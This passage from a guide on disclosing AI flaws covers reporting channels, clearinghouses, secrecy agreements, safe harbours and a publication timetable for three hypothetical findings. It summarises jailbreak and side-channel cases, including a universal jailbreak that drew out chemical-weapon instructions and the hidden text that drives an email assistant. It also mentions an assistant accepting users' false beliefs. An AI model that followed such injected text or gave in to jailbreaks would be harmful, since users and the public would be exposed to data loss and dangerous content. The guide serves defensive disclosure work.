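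Whether detailed results mainly help attackers or defenders can depend on the subject. MLCommons treats every release as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm it could cause. It doesn't expect to ever publish separate results for each model on weapons of mass destruction. It probably will publish them on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts advised that they would help organizations that respond to abuse.

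Inaccuracy is also a reason to withhold results. The benchmark has only 24 original prompts for each type of harm, and its automated judge makes more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable. MLCommons won't publish a model's results for a type of harm until it can report a proper margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, likewise recommends reporting uncertainty and withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil later tests.

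### Flaws that affect several developers

Finding B, the jailbreak, works on several companies' models. If the group tells only one company, users of the other models remain exposed, and that company's announcement of a fix may alert attackers. The group should normally tell every affected developer on the same day. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organization.

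Each additional recipient could leak the technique. If each company independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with three companies and 43 per cent with 28 (1 − 0.98^28). The group can reduce the risk by testing each model first and sending the working prompts only to developers whose models are vulnerable. It can also begin with a general warning and send the prompts once a responsible person replies.

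*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from indirect traces of a system's activity. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the flaw by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November, and might never have done so if they had waited for all 28 providers.

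Barton-Cooper, a researcher who tests AI safeguards, had a similar experience with a jailbreak described in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*. Some developers fixed it, while others kept releasing new models that were vulnerable to it. The jailbreak worked in 99 per cent of attempts on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 but 20 per cent on Kimi K3. Turning on the models' reasoning mode cut these rates to 24 per cent and zero, respectively. A developer therefore needs results for its own model and settings rather than an average.

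Notifying everybody is also a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

### A centre to coordinate disclosure

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues called for better infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone a flaw affects. Longpre and Appel describe their proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, which would take one report from a finder and pass it to the model's developer, companies that build products on the model, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set a publication date and handle requests for more time.

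The centre would take over much of the group's work on finding B, including arguing with three companies about three different dates. But it would also hold reports of many unrepaired flaws in one place, making it an attractive target. FLARE-AI, the reporting form, reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but it leaves reporters to negotiate a common deadline and chase any company that doesn't answer.

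CERT/CC now does part of the proposed centre's job. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating disclosures. Specialists at CERT/CC review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is justified. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices.

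This arrangement still falls well short of the proposal. FLARE-AI started with only a few recipients. CERT/CC chooses which cases to coordinate, and its experience is mainly with security. It would be sensible to send finding B to CERT/CC, but it might decline finding C.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. They say that many companies have no official channel for jailbreaks, most existing programmes impose strict secrecy, and developers rate the reports themselves by rules that outsiders can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that estimated the cost of breaking four leading models.

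In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI, Grok's developer, about a universal jailbreak. The message included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. The pair also tried Google's feedback function and found no place to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its researchers emailed Anthropic's safety address in April 2026 and again in May without getting meaningful feedback. They then wrote to Anthropic researchers whose addresses they found on published papers, and one answered. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on.

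Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the rules for rating jailbreaks, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals.
- Accept reports all year and about many kinds of harm, including weapons and hacking.
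- Regularly share jailbreaks and defences with other developers. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this among its members.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would rate each jailbreak, notify all the affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited period of secrecy. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from a fund that developers pay into, and report how long each company took to fix its models.

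The two proposals for a central body differ on anonymity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to verify finders' identities, which would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers. Longpre and Appel want developers' reporting systems to accept anonymous reports, which would protect finders who fear legal action. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports but require identification before it shares other people's findings or pays a reward.

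As the pair acknowledge, Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel for Fable 5 is open to everyone and requires no non-disclosure agreement. It pays nothing, but finders may tell other companies and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The complaint that there is no safe channel is therefore too broad if it includes hacking, but it is much stronger for biological and chemical weapons.

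Their explanation for companies' silence is less certain. They suggest that a company may ignore a report because a written record could help someone sue it later, but a busy or badly organized safety team would produce the same silence. Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, though the cipher researchers' experience supports them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* also supports them, since it found that vendors frequently exclude jailbreaks.

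### Secrecy after a fix

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose the test questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

There are good reasons for some of this. Fixing a jailbreak rarely removes the whole weakness, so a published prompt could help attackers write a variant that still works. The original prompt may also work on a competitor's model. Publishing the test questions would make the next round of tests less reliable and could show attackers which information to look for. In biology, one mistake could be catastrophic, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous prompt once it is public.

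These reasons justify keeping prompts and harmful answers secret, perhaps permanently, but not concealing that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company took four months to fix it. That information is almost useless to attackers, but customers and governments could use it to judge the safeguards. Anthropic also expects much more openness from the makers of other software, whose flaws it plans to publish within weeks. A software patch removes a bug more completely than a classifier removes a jailbreak, but this difference supports withholding only the technique.

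Broad secrecy agreements can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some finders refuse to sign them and others post their jailbreaks on social media. They also think it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about a jailbreak that affects both. If the group wants to enter finding B in a biology programme, it should not sign until it has written permission to notify the other developers.

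### Legal protection for testers

A safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, removes some of the legal risk of testing, but many don't clearly cover jailbreaks. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over such research if it follows the policy's rules. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", although it invites people to report jailbreaks by email. Someone who reports a jailbreak this way may therefore have no clear protection for the tests behind the report.

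The company's ordinary terms of service can add to the risk. Cohen and Sherrets note in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that many terms prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. A company could argue that the script the group used for its 400 attempts at finding B broke such a rule.

HackerOne has written a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, that its customers can adopt to authorize responsible AI testing, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. It should make expectations clearer, but it protects testers only from the companies that adopt it, not from other companies or prosecutors. Cohen and Sherrets, who work for HackerOne, say the company has urged the US Department of Justice to extend its protections for security research to AI research.

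Anthropic reserves the right to decide whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and Appel propose that companies take legal action only if there is evidence that the tester broke the published rules, which gives testers a clearer standard to rely on. Before testing, the group should save a copy of the applicable rules and ask in writing about anything unclear.

### Publishing findings A, B and C

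The table gives a reasonable plan for the three findings. It uses Transluce's 60 days as the limit for findings A and B. The two weeks for finding C are a judgement, since no policy sets a period for it.

| | Finding A | Finding B | Finding C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom to tell first** | The maker of the email assistant, and the model's developer if the model contributes | All affected developers on the same day, and CERT/CC | The assistant's developer |
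| **When to publish** | After the fix, or after 60 days | After the fixes, or after 60 days | Two weeks after notice |
| **What to publish** | The effect on users, the success rate, the fix and, once it no longer works, the test email | The general type of jailbreak, the models affected, the success rates and the dated severity rating | The method, both rates with their intervals, and all 200 conversations |
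| **What to withhold** | Some wordings, for later tests | The prompts, harmful answers and working exploits | A new set of questions, for later tests |

If the maker of the email assistant hasn't replied after 15 days, the group can ask CERT/CC to help. If the maker is close to a fix on day 60, the group could reasonably wait two more weeks. Otherwise the group should publish a warning that leaves out the hidden text and tells users how to protect themselves, for example by turning off the assistant's permission to send mail.

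The deadline could conflict with a company's rules. Under its main bounty, Anthropic supports publication but asks finders to wait for written confirmation. If finding A were in an Anthropic product, the group might lose its safe harbour by publishing on day 60 without that confirmation. It should mention the date in its first message, while there is still time to agree on it.

For finding B, suppose two developers block the jailbreak within a month and a third never answers. On day 60 the group can publish its summary and name all three. Naming the third developer may attract some attackers, but they would still have to find the technique, and customers need to know which product remains vulnerable. The prompts should stay private as long as they work on any widely used model, which may be permanently if one of those models is open-weight.

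The group can publish Finding C in full because the conversations contain invented patients and nothing that helps an attacker. Two weeks is long enough for the developer to check the figures and point out errors, though too short to retrain a model. If the developer objects that the group chose unusually plausible false beliefs, the group can print the objection beside the results and let readers examine the conversations.
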